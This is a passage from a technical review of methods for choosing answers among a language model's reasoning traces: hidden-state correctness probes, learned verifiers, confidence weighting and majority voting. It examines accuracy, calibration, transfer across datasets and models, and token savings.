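These tests could hardly have found a significant gain. On average, the two votes differed on only 3.6 problems per comparison. A two-sided sign test needs at least six differences, all in the same direction, to reach p < 0.05, and at least 14 after the correction for 280 tests. Althoubi acknowledges this limitation and treats the 98.5% as the more important evidence, which seems right. The study shows that weighting eight votes makes very little difference, but it can't rule out a small gain.

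Weighting by agreement also had little chance of changing the answer. If each trace's weight is the agreement rate of its own answer, the most common answer increases its lead. Agreement weighting accounts for 40 of the 280 comparisons.

The evidence is even weaker for correctness probes, because the "last-token probe" may not read hidden states at all. Althoubi also tested only weighting and explicitly excluded methods that discard low-scoring traces before the vote. CLUE's best results come from that kind of method, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

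### What a better verifier gains and loses

Average accuracy can hide large gains on problems where the majority is wrong. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (Korman, 2026) separates these problems from the rest. Its verifier is a second language model, not a probe, and is trained to reconstruct the reasoning from the question and the answer. It scores a trace by the average log-probability per token that it gives to the reasoning. Training raises this score for correct traces and lowers it for wrong ones.

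Korman trained Qwen3-0.6B with reinforcement learning, then sampled 32 traces per problem from it. The problems come from GSM8K and from Countdown, where the model must combine four numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The comparison uses only problems with both right and wrong traces. The verifier picks the trace with the highest score.

| Problems | Number | Majority voting | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
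| Countdown, correct traces in the minority | 1,387 | 38.8% | 92.9% |
| Countdown, correct traces in the majority | 2,096 | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| GSM8K, correct traces in the minority | 141 | 19.3% | 38.3% |
| GSM8K, correct traces in the majority | 331 | 99.7% | 92.7% |

On GSM8K, the verifier doubles the success rate when correct traces are in the minority, a gain of about 27 problems. But it also loses about 23 problems by overruling correct majorities, so the two methods nearly tie overall, at 76.5% for the verifier and 75.4% for voting. A probe that ties with voting overall could likewise be solving different problems from those voting solves.

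This suggests using the verifier only when the vote is likely to be wrong. Those cases are hard to recognise without the answer key. A close vote is one clue, but the vote is not close when a model repeats the same mistake in nearly every trace.

Countdown has no such trade-off, because the verifier hardly ever overrules a correct majority. It is probably a favourable case, since the answer is a complete arithmetic expression, which reveals much more about the solution than the single number that answers a GSM8K problem. Several different expressions may also be correct, which can split the vote. In practice, nobody needs a learned verifier for Countdown, because a program can evaluate the expression.

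### What could reconcile the results

CLUE's gains conflict less with the near ties elsewhere than they seem to, because the studies use the scores differently. Suppose 24 of 64 traces are correct, 32 share one wrong answer and eight give other wrong answers. If the scores are again bell-shaped with a within-problem AUROC of 0.65, the 16 highest-scoring traces would include about nine correct ones and six with the shared wrong answer. A vote among those 16 would usually return the correct answer.

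For a weighted vote over all 64 traces to choose the right answer, the right traces would have to score at least a third higher on average than those with the shared wrong answer. A probe with the same AUROC might give averages of 0.60 and 0.50. The totals would then be 14.4 for the right answer and 16 for the wrong one, so the wrong answer would still win. Keeping only the top quarter of traces roughly doubles the ratio of right traces to those with the shared wrong answer, so it can overturn a lead of less than about two to one, but not a lead of 40 traces to 10.

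Filtering also needs enough traces that a few misleading scores matter little. The top quarter of 64 traces is 16, which is enough, but the top quarter of eight is only two, so filtering becomes nearly the same as picking the top-scoring trace and is similarly vulnerable to misleading scores. Althoubi's study didn't test filtering, and its eight traces would have been too few to test it well. Xi and colleagues had up to 32 traces but used the probe to pick one trace, not to filter the vote.

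The number of wrong votes that any selection rule can correct depends on the strength of the model. Across the six AIME comparisons in Liang and colleagues' table, the vote was wrong but at least one of the 64 traces was right in 23 cases. Fourteen of these came from Nemotron-1.5B, the weakest model, and only four from DeepSeek-8B. DeepSeek-8B gained two problems over the two years of AIME, half of those available, but this gain is too small to measure reliably.

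The kind of question probably matters too. On AIME, CLUE's net gain of nine problems is 39% of the 23 cases in which voting failed but some trace was right. Its net gain on GPQA is also nine, but that is only about 4% of the roughly 208 such cases. Many of those 208 cases reflect lucky guesses, which inflate pass@64 on multiple-choice questions. But CLUE's averages also come entirely from mathematics and may fit science questions less well. A probe may also have less information to use on factual questions, which often involve no calculation.

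Most of these benchmarks are also too small to detect the gains that seem plausible. Suppose that on 5% of problems either a probe or a plain vote is right, but not both, and that the probe is the right one in two thirds of those cases. The probe would then improve accuracy by 1.7 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting this with a sign test, a study would need about 70 such problems, or about 1,400 problems in total. That is nearly three times the size of MATH-500 and more than 45 years of AIME problems at the exam's current length.

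## Do probes still work on new subjects, harder problems and other models?

Majority voting and stated confidence work straight away on a new subject or model, but a probe first needs graded traces from the model whose hidden states it reads. How practical a probe is depends on how many traces it needs and how well it works on problems unlike those it was trained on.

### What the labels cost

Zhang and colleagues needed relatively little data, since they ran each model once on at most 1,000 training problems per dataset. CLUE, which compares a trace with past successes and failures, uses 20,000 graded traces per model. In *Hidden States as Early Signals*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a scorer called STEP on 10,000 traces per model, half of them wrong. Subhnil and colleagues sampled 144,000 traces from each of their two models, across 35,854 problems, in addition to the rollouts.

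A strong model makes few mistakes, so collecting wrong traces takes many attempts. In Althoubi's data, Qwen3-8B with reasoning on gets about 96% of its MATH-500 traces right. Collecting the 10,000 wrong traces that CLUE uses would take about 234,000 attempts at problems of that difficulty. On AIME, where 72% of its traces are right, it would take 36,000 attempts, but each is about three times as long. Those 36,000 traces would be enough for a 64-trace vote on about 560 AIME problems, so someone with only a few dozen hard problems to solve would do better to vote.

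Training a probe also requires an answer key, which is easy to get for contest mathematics and much harder to get for open-ended questions in law or medicine. Researchers may therefore want to train a probe on a subject with an answer key and use it on subjects without one.

### From one dataset to another

Zhang and colleagues tested this with R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Each cell gives the AUROC and then the calibration error:

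| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.82 / 0.05 | 0.84 / 0.03 | 0.80 / 0.10 | 0.67 / 0.07 |
| GSM8K | – | 0.80 / 0.08 | 0.69 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.10 |
| MATH | 0.83 / 0.04 | – | 0.76 / 0.28 | 0.63 / 0.08 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 / 0.17 | 0.74 / 0.19 | 0.81 / 0.31 | – |

The top row matters because correctness is harder to predict on some datasets, whatever signal is used. In Althoubi's study, even agreement, which involves no training, predicted correctness less well for Qwen3-8B on the other four benchmarks than on MATH-500. A lower AUROC on a new dataset is therefore evidence of poor transfer only if a probe trained on that dataset does better.

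By that standard, probes transfer well between GSM8K and MATH. On AIME, probes trained on these two datasets rank answers somewhat less well than a probe trained on AIME, and their calibration is much worse. On the logic puzzles, they score 0.56 and 0.63, but even a probe trained on the puzzles scores only 0.67, so most of the MATH-trained probe's weakness there comes from the puzzles rather than the change of subject.

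The AIME column is the least reliable because the test has 323 intermediate answers from only 30 problems, and only about 12% of those answers are correct. The logic-trained probe's 0.81 is therefore too uncertain to support a strong conclusion.

The easy transfer between GSM8K and MATH may also be slightly misleading. Nwadike and colleagues point out that the MATH problems were public before the models were trained, so a probe might partly detect answers that the model has memorised. Detecting memorised answers would help less on the AIME 2025 problems, which came out after the R1-Distill models.

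The other five models gave similar but more varied results. In four of them, probes trained on either GSM8K or MATH reached AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.90 on the other dataset. The exception was QwQ-32B, whose MATH-trained probe scored 0.55 on GSM8K, barely above chance.

### Good ranking, bad thresholds

A change in the model's accuracy alone can make a probe's probabilities inaccurate without affecting its ranking of answers. Suppose a probe detects a pattern that appears in 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, both on an easy set and on a hard set of 1,000 problems each. The model gets 80% of the easy problems right and 20% of the hard ones.

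| | Correct answers with the pattern | Wrong answers with the pattern | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy set | 640 | 40 | 94% |
| Hard set | 160 | 160 | 50% |

A probe trained on the easy set learns to assign a score of 0.94 to answers with the pattern. Its AUROC is 0.8 on both sets, because the pattern separates right from wrong answers equally well in each. But trusting every answer that scores above 0.9 means that 6% of the accepted answers are wrong on the easy set and 50% are wrong on the hard one.

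If only the accuracy has changed, the correction is simple. Let $\pi$ be the model's accuracy on the training problems, $\pi'$ its accuracy on the new ones, and $p$ the probe's score. The corrected score $p'$ satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

In the example, the odds of 16 to 1 become 1 to 1, or 50%, which is correct. Estimating $\pi'$ takes some graded answers to the new problems, but far fewer than training a probe does.

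Real probes are not this simple, because their scores also respond to difficulty. We can use the calibration errors to estimate how much. About 70% of R1-Distill-Llama-8B's answers were correct on the MATH test, and the MATH-trained probe's average score there must have been close to 0.7. On AIME, where 12% of answers were correct and the calibration error was 0.28, its average score was at most 0.40. The probe's scores therefore fell on the harder problems, but not by enough to match the drop in accuracy.

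The six models together suggest that the drop in accuracy matters a lot. Zhang and colleagues don't give the share of correct answers in each AIME test, but the probes' accuracy, precision and recall imply it approximately:

| Model | Correct answers in the AIME test | Calibration error of the MATH-trained probe |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 12% | 0.28 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 15% | 0.18 |
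| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 31% | 0.18 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 42% | 0.16 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 52% | 0.10 |
| QwQ-32B | 58% | 0.07 |

For the two 32-billion-parameter models, the MATH-trained probe was at least as well calibrated on AIME as the probe trained on AIME. The 8B Llama model in the paper's main table was the worst case of the six. The GSM8K-trained probes don't show this pattern. Their second-largest error on AIME, 0.23, was for QwQ-32B, so a change in accuracy can't fully explain the errors. Xi and colleagues' trivia-trained probe gave scores that were far too low on MATH-500, so the error isn't always overconfidence.

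### From mathematics to science and general questions

Several studies find that probes transfer less well to a new field than to a new dataset in the same field. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its probes transferred reasonably well between datasets in one field, especially mathematics, but not consistently between fields. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on trivia questions, using hidden states from before the model had written anything. They predicted success on other factual datasets but did poorly on mathematics. Xi and colleagues' trivia-trained probe did rank mathematics answers well. This may be because it reads the hidden state after the reasoning, but the two studies also used different models and test sets.

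Training on many fields doesn't guarantee success either. Khanmohammadi and colleagues included 1,000 medical exam questions in their training data, but nearly all the methods had flat calibration curves on MedMCQA, another set of medical questions. With these methods, answers with high scores were right hardly more often than answers with middling ones, so changing the threshold can't fix the problem.

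The evidence on selecting answers is more encouraging, although the gains in science are small. CLUE's averages come from AIME and MATH problems, and across three models, its best version solved nine more GPQA questions than voting. The CLUE paper takes this as a sign that the method detects a fundamental property of reasoning rather than patterns specific to mathematics. Testing that would require building a second set of averages from science questions and checking whether they do better on GPQA, which the paper doesn't do.

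STEP provides a broader test. Its small network reads the last-layer hidden state at the end of each paragraph of reasoning, and a trace's score is the average over its paragraphs so far. The model starts 64 traces in parallel. Whenever the GPU's memory fills up, STEP deletes the unfinished trace with the lowest score, and at the end it takes a weighted vote among the traces that remain. All the training problems came from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) between 2012 and 2023. These are the gains over a plain vote among 64 traces, in percentage points:

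| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT 2024 and 2025 | +6.3 | +3.4 | +1.2 |
| AIME 2025 | +1.6 | +1.7 | +0.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | +0.4 | +1.1 | +0.4 |
| EquiBench (comparing programs) | +3.6 | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| DivLogicEval (logic) | +1.4 | +1.5 | +0.3 |

All 15 differences are positive, including those for code and logic, so a scorer trained only on mathematics evidently does not hurt results in other subjects. The GPQA gains are about one or two questions out of 198.

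Some of the improvement may come from trace length rather than the scores. STEP can delete only unfinished traces, and wrong traces tend to run longer. On one AIME problem, wrong traces averaged 42,500 tokens and correct ones 35,300. Deleting unfinished traces at random would therefore also remove more wrong traces than correct ones.

CLUE also did much worse at judging individual answers outside mathematics. On WebInstruct-verified, a collection of questions on physics, law, finance and the humanities, it classified 60.4% of answers correctly for Nemotron-1.5B and 59.2% for Polaris-4B, compared with 78% to 85% on AIME. The researchers built new averages from 5,000 questions in the same collection, so the drop isn't a failure of transfer. Either the hidden states contain less information about correctness on such questions, or using one average for successes and one for failures is too crude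 for such varied subjects.

Even 60% accuracy may overstate how well the method works. The paper's table lists counts of 1,263 and 2,737 for Nemotron-1.5B, which appear to be its correct and wrong answers. If so, marking every answer wrong would have been 68% accurate. CLUE was still more accurate than GPT-4o, which judged the same answers without an answer key and was right 54.0% and 48.1% of the time.

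### From one model to another

A new model usually needs a new probe and new labels. Its hidden states may differ in length from those of the original model, and even when the lengths match, a direction that correlates with correctness in one model has no particular meaning in another.

One way around this is to run the first model's finished trace through a second model and read the second model's hidden states. CLUE tested this with four models on AIME 2024. Nemotron-1.5B and Polaris-4B had been trained with reinforcement learning, while DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-4B had learned mainly by imitating other models' reasoning. Ranking DeepSeek-7B's traces with Nemotron gave 80.0% accuracy, against a baseline of 76.7%. Ranking Qwen3-4B's traces with Polaris gave 83.3%, against 80.0% when Qwen3-4B ranked its own.

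The researchers conclude that models trained by reinforcement learning are better verifiers. Their explanation is that a model trained by imitation learns only from correct reasoning, whereas reinforcement learning also penalises failures, which could make right and wrong traces easier to tell apart in the hidden states. The hypothesis is reasonable, but each of these differences is a single problem out of 30, and the four models also differ in size and training data.

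Other results count against it. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B also learned by imitation, and in the main experiments CLUE's vote among its top 16 traces beat plain voting on all three benchmarks. Simple probes also predicted correctness well for Zhang and colleagues' R1-Distill models, which learned by imitation too. On three of four datasets, their probes for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had better Brier scores than those for QwQ-32B, a model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning.

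Signals that don't depend on hidden states are easier to move. Althoubi fitted the formula that combines six signals, such as agreement and length, on one family of models and applied it to another. The table gives the AUROC and then the calibration error, on benchmarks that were not part of the fitting:

| Fitted on | Applied to Gemma-3 | Applied to Olmo-3 | Applied to Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 0.819 / 0.148 | 0.837 / 0.343 | 0.728 / 0.142 |
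| Olmo-3 | 0.813 / 0.264 | 0.870 / 0.097 | 0.843 / 0.152 |
| Qwen3 | 0.806 / 0.189 | 0.864 / 0.097 | 0.843 / 0.099 |

Althoubi concludes that a formula fitted on one model mostly keeps its ranking ability when applied to another, but not its calibration. The three largest calibration errors all involve Gemma-3. The worst was 0.343, when the formula fitted on Gemma-3 was applied to Olmo-3, compared with 0.097 for Olmo-3's own formula. However, the formula fitted on Qwen3 was as well calibrated on Olmo-3 as Olmo-3's own.

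Trace length probably explains part of this. The Gemma-3 models have no reasoning training, and their MATH-500 answers are about a seventh as long as those of the Olmo-3 reasoning models. If a formula fitted on Gemma-3 gives long answers lower scores, it would score nearly all of Olmo-3's answers too low but keep them in mostly the same order. Althoubi doesn't test this explanation.

### How large the tested models are

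Comparisons between majority voting and scores that clearly come from hidden states appear to stop at models with about 15 billion parameters, far smaller than the strongest open-weight models. Xi and colleagues found a near tie on Qwen3-14B, and STEP's largest model is of similar size. *TrajSelector* (2025), which also selects answers using hidden states, reports an improvement over voting among 32 traces from Qwen3-14B on six mathematics contests. Althoubi compared weighted voting with plain voting on models with up to 32 billion parameters. One of the weights was the "last-token probe", but the paper never says that this signal reads hidden states. The table gives the largest model in each kind of test:

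| Test | Largest model | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an answer with hidden states, compared with majority voting | About 15 billion parameters | Xi and colleagues |
| Weighting votes by various confidence signals, compared with majority voting | 32 billion | Althoubi |
| Predicting correctness, compared with the spread of ten samples | 31 billion | Braun and colleagues |
| Predicting correctness, without repeated sampling | 70 billion | Zhang and colleagues |
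| Predicting which answer the model will give | 671 billion | Boppana and colleagues |

The last row refers to *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which studied DeepSeek-R1 and the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS. *Reasoning Theater* trained probes on multiple-choice questions from MMLU to predict the model's final choice. Linear probes that read a single token performed near chance. Probes that learned how much weight to give each token in the trace worked well, and they also worked on GPQA-Diamond. Further training on 20 questions made almost no difference.

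This is good evidence that probes work on very large models and transfer to harder questions. The labels are also easy to get, because no answer key is needed. But because the labels are the model's own final answers, we can't use the probe to judge whether to trust an answer. If the model is about to choose a wrong option, the ideal probe predicts that option with full confidence.

No company appears to have published a comparison of correctness probes with voting on its own closed reasoning models. The closest published work is still a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues, whose largest model had 52 billion parameters and no reasoning training. Google uses probes on Gemini to detect misuse, so probes are practical on a large commercial system, but detecting misuse is a different task from predicting correctness. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations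 of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to turn activations into written explanations, not a correctness probe.

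## Can a probe reduce the number of traces or tokens needed?

A probe that is only as accurate as majority voting could still be worth using if it needed less computation. A probe can score a single trace, while a vote needs several, so a fair comparison gives both methods the same number of generated tokens.

Suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens per trace on a set of 100 problems. An eight-trace vote on every problem uses 8 million tokens. Someone with a probe could instead score the first trace for each problem, accept the answer on 70 problems, and run an eight-trace vote on the other 30. That takes 70 + 30 × 8 = 310 traces, or 3.1 million tokens, which is 61% fewer. But 3.1 million tokens is also enough for a plain three-trace vote on every problem. The probe is useful only if it beats that smaller vote, and studies often compare it only with the largest vote.

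### Stopping a trace early

The simplest way to save tokens is to end a trace once it has reached an answer that is probably right. Zhang and colleagues used their probe to score each intermediate answer in order. They cut the trace when a score first exceeded a threshold and returned that answer. They tested this on MATH with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, limiting each trace to 10,000 tokens.

| Rule | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
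|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 88.6% | – |
| Stop above 0.9 | 88.6% | 19% |
| Stop above 0.85 | 88.2% | about 24% |

The loss at 0.85 amounts to about two problems in 500. With a threshold of 0.8, the probe reached 87.4% accuracy. The baseline, which stops after a fixed number of intermediate answers, reached about 82.5% with a similar number of tokens.

This baseline is easy to beat because it allows the same number of answers on easy and hard problems. Even a score that measured only difficulty would do better, by stopping early on easy problems and late on hard ones. A stronger baseline would stop when the model reaches the same answer twice, which doesn't require access to hidden states. Zhang and colleagues also didn't choose a threshold in advance, so someone who had to set one before seeing the results might do slightly worse.

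The experiment used one trace per problem and had no comparison with voting. It shows that a probe can preserve the accuracy of a single trace with fewer tokens, whereas voting is meant to exceed that accuracy. The saved tokens could be used for only a few more votes. If each trace is 24% shorter, about ten and a half short traces use as many tokens as eight full ones. It is also unknown whether voting over short traces would be as accurate as voting over the same number of full ones.

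### Voting only when the first answer looks doubtful

Piotrowski and colleagues used LiLaVe, their hidden-state verifier, to decide when to vote. In their conditional majority voting, the model writes one solution and LiLaVe scores it. If the score is above a threshold, that answer stands. Otherwise the model writes more solutions and the most common answer wins. If a fraction $f$ of problems fall below the threshold and each of these gets $k$ extra solutions, the average number of solutions per problem is

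$$1 + fk.$$

When a quarter of problems fall below the threshold and each of those gets 16 extra solutions, the average is five solutions per problem. Piotrowski and colleagues varied the threshold and tried between one and 256 extra solutions, again mainly with Llama 3.1 8B. They conclude that the method makes voting more efficient, but they present accuracy and sample counts only as curves, so the paper gives no exact saving to compare with other methods.

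The method is plausible because a low first score tended to go with more varied answers in later samples, so the extra votes go to problems where the model's answers disagree. But when a wrong first answer gets a high score, the method skips the vote and keeps the wrong answer. This could be common, since Subhnil and colleagues' probe accepted about 80% of wrong answers of most kinds at a cutoff of 0.5.

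Piotrowski and colleagues also found that the best sampling temperature for plain voting depends on the number of votes. A fair test at equal compute should therefore tune the temperature separately for small and large numbers of votes.

Another experiment used the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B to score Phi-3.5-mini's solutions. The AUROC on MATH-500 was 0.91, compared with 0.93 using Phi's own hidden states. This could help someone who can read a model's solutions but not its hidden states. However, Llama has to process every solution, and a count of generated tokens doesn't include that computation.

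### Why a difficulty score can allocate samples

A score with no information about individual attempts can still help decide how many traces to generate for each problem, because that decision depends on comparing problems. Suppose a model always solves 90 of 100 problems. On the other ten, each trace is right 40% of the time and the wrong answers are spread over six values, as in the earlier voting example. Generating eight traces for every problem uses 800 traces and gives about 97 right answers, because the vote succeeds on 71% of the hard problems. Generating one trace for each easy problem and 64 for each hard one uses only 730 traces and gives almost 100 right answers.

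The same allocation can also lower the vote's success rate. If one wrong answer comes up 50% of the time on the hard problems, as on the second problem in that example, going from eight traces to 64 lowers the rate from 38% to about 20%. Difficulty is the same in both cases, so a score that measures only difficulty does not show which problems will benefit from more traces.

In *Breaking the Pre-Sampling Barrier*, Yoon, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested a probe that can measure only difficulty, because it reads the model's activations on the question before any answer exists. They trained it to separate the easiest of MATH's five levels from the hardest. Their method, ACTSC, samples one trace for a problem if its difficulty score is below the benchmark's average. For the rest, it keeps sampling until more than half of the answers agree.

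With Gemma 3 4B on MATH-500, ACTSC used 5.2 traces per problem instead of 40, a reduction of 87%. Its accuracy was 70.0%, compared with 67.6% for the 40-trace vote. There is little reason to expect a smaller vote to be more accurate, so the gain may be mostly chance. On the two AIME exams, ACTSC used 25% to 55% fewer traces across three non-reasoning models, and its accuracy stayed within one problem of the full vote's.

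It is unclear how much of the saving comes from the probe. Adaptive-Consistency, an older method without a probe, sampled until the answers reached 95% agreement and used 10.6 traces with Gemma on MATH-500. ACTSC accepted any agreement above 50%, but the researchers did not test that looser threshold without the probe.

### Deleting weak traces during a vote

STEP, Liang and colleagues' method of deleting low-scoring traces when GPU memory fills up, saves tokens during the vote itself. The study also tested DeepConf, in a version that stops traces with low token certainty. These are the tokens generated per problem, with accuracy in brackets:

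| Model | Benchmark | Plain 64-trace vote | DeepConf | STEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | AIME 2025 | 1,454k (86.7%) | 842k (90.0%) | 1,132k (88.3%) |
| | GPQA-Diamond | 569k (68.1%) | 379k (67.6%) | 540k (68.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 1,691k (83.3%) | 916k (81.7%) | 990k (85.0%) |
| | GPQA-Diamond | 730k (67.1%) | 420k (68.7%) | 636k (68.2%) |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | AIME 2025 | 1,027k (86.7%) | 537k (85.8%) | 503k (87.5%) |
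| | GPQA-Diamond | 763k (76.3%) | 402k (74.8%) | 442k (76.7%) |

STEP used fewer tokens than the plain vote and was more accurate in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, so it would probably also beat a smaller plain vote that used the same number of tokens. The comparison with DeepConf is less clear, because STEP was more accurate in 13 of the 15 combinations but DeepConf used fewer tokens in 13. The study doesn't compare the two at equal token counts.

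The accuracy gains seem to come from weighting the votes rather than from deleting traces. Liang and colleagues also tested two models on three benchmarks with all 64 traces kept and weighted by STEP's scores. In all six combinations, this was either as accurate as STEP with deletion or more accurate, by up to 2.5 points. Deletion therefore saves tokens but slightly reduces accuracy.

STEP cuts running time much more than it cuts tokens. On HMMT 2025, the DeepSeek model spent 1,526 seconds per problem waiting for memory and 1,256 seconds generating tokens under plain voting. With STEP it spent no time waiting and 1,024 seconds generating. Total time fell by 63%, but generating time fell by only 18%. Most of the speed-up came from freeing memory, and deleting traces at random would also free memory.

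These counts exclude the 10,000 traces used to train the scorer. If those traces were as long as Qwen3-4B-Thinking's traces on the 2024 and 2025 HMMT problems, they took about 283 million tokens. STEP saves about 680,000 tokens per problem on HMMT, so it would have to run on roughly 420 such problems to save as many tokens as the training traces used.

### Sampling and voting by token certainty

A probe also has to beat methods that need no training on hidden states. Zhou and colleagues based one such method on their finding that token certainty early in a trace mainly reflects the problem, while certainty near the end reflects the attempt more. For each problem, they sample traces until 32 have an average certainty above a threshold over their first 1,000 tokens, or until they have 256 traces in total. They set the threshold for each model on a separate mathematics contest. They then count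 votes from all traces with valid answers, including those below the threshold. They weight the votes by rank, so the trace with the lowest certainty over its last 500 tokens gets a weight of 1, the next lowest gets 2, and so on.

They simulated the method by replaying stored traces from five reasoning models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond. The averages are:

| Sampling | Vote | Accuracy | Tokens, relative to 256 traces |
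|---|---|---|---|
| 256 traces | Plain | 78.71% | 100% |
| 128 traces | Plain | 78.63% | 50% |
| 32 traces | Plain | 78.27% | 12.5% |
| By early certainty | Plain | 78.44% | 17.6% |
| By early certainty | Weighted by late certainty | 79.54% | 17.6% |
| 256 traces | Weighted by late certainty | 79.71% | 100% |

The full method gains 0.83 points over the 256-trace vote with 82.4% fewer tokens. But a plain vote over 32 traces uses 87.5% fewer tokens and loses only 0.44 points, so most of the saving comes from dropping the last 224 traces, which contribute little. Compared with the 32-trace vote, the full method gains 1.27 points and uses about 40% more tokens.

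Nearly all of that gain comes from the weights. With plain voting, sampling by early certainty is only 0.17 points better than taking 32 traces for every problem, and it uses more traces. One reason is that the rule never takes fewer than 32 traces, so it can't save any on easy problems. It takes the extra traces on hard problems, where a larger vote may only confirm a wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues don't report a weighted vote over a fixed 32 traces, which might achieve most of the gain with the fewest traces.

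The gain also depends on the model. Compared with the plain 256-trace vote, the full method raised accuracy by 0.9 to 2.1 points for the three least accurate models. It made no difference for GPT-OSS-20B and lowered the accuracy of Gemma 4 26B, the strongest model, by 0.5 points.

Adaptive-Consistency reached 78.65% in the same study, with token use listed at 36.3%. The token figure looks odd because the method averaged only 26.1 traces per problem, about 10% of 256, so its traces would have to be 3.6 times as long as the average. Harder problems do get both longer traces and more of them, but the gap is large enough to make this comparison doubtful.

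### Regenerating the end of a trace

Another signal is whether the model reaches the same answer when it finishes the same reasoning twice. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, cut each trace after 75% of its tokens and had the model write a new ending. An answer is more likely to be right if the new ending reaches it again. For GPT-OSS-120B on a set of olympiad-level science problems, the new ending repeated correct answers 66% of the time and wrong ones 22%.

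If a 10,000-token trace gets a new ending of the usual length, the pair uses 12,500 tokens. A budget of 80,000 tokens then covers six pairs instead of eight separate traces, so the signal has to make up for the lost votes.

In the version with the strongest weighting, an answer that appears in both of a trace's endings gets a weight of 1, and one that appears in only one gets 1/8. Suppose five traces give the wrong answer, 113, and two give the correct answer, 131. Both traces that gave 131 give it again in their new endings, but only one of the five that gave 113 does, and the other four give different answers. The total for 131 is 2, while the total for 113 is 1 + 4/8 = 1.5, so the correct answer wins. If single appearances had a weight of 1/2, 113 would win by 3 to 2.

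Iwase and colleagues also worked out when the method succeeds with unlimited traces and only two possible answers. Let $p$ be the chance that a trace is right, and let $r_C$ and $r_W$ be the chances that a right and a wrong answer come back. Pairs with two different endings add the same weight to both answers, so only the repeated answers matter. The correct one wins if $p\,r_C > (1-p)\,r_W$, or

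$$p > \frac{r_W}{r_C + r_W}.$$

With the rates above, $p$ has to exceed about 25%, compared with 50% for plain voting. The 25% figure is probably too low for hard problems, because correct answers were returned less often on problems the model rarely solved.

In a comparison with token certainty, P(True) and stated confidence on five reasoning models and four benchmarks, prefix consistency had the highest within-problem AUROC in 15 of the 20 settings, with values from 0.54 to 0.80. Stated confidence ranged from 0.44 to 0.61, so it barely helped to separate correct from incorrect attempts at the same problem. The comparison did not include a hidden-state probe. A probe that separated attempts as well as prefix consistency would have an advantage at the same number of tokens, because it needs no second ending.

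Iwase and colleagues measured how many tokens each method needs to get 99% of the way from single-trace accuracy to the limit of plain voting. Prefix consistency needed a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens than plain voting, and up to 21 times fewer. The 99% target makes the savings look large because plain voting improves very slowly near its limit. For GPT-OSS-120B on the science problems, plain voting needed 107,000 tokens per problem to get 90% of the way and 2.5 million to get 99%. Prefix consistency needed roughly half as many tokens for the 90% target and about a twentieth as many for the 99% target. The difference in accuracy was small. One version of prefix consistency scored 50.4% at a million tokens, while the limit of plain voting was 50.0%.

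Ministral3-14B benefited more on AIME 2025. Plain voting had an accuracy limit of 57.6%, and one version of prefix consistency reached 59.5% with a million tokens per problem and 61.6% with five million.

Adaptive-Consistency used far fewer tokens than prefix consistency when the model was already strong. Nemotron3-30B solved 90% of AIME 2025 with a single trace, and plain voting levelled off at 97%. To reach 99% of that plateau, Adaptive-Consistency needed about a fifth of the tokens of plain voting, while prefix consistency needed more than plain voting did. When the first few traces nearly always agree on the right answer, stopping there saves more tokens than regenerating their endings. Iwase and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, using prefix consistency to weight the votes and agreement to determine when to stop.
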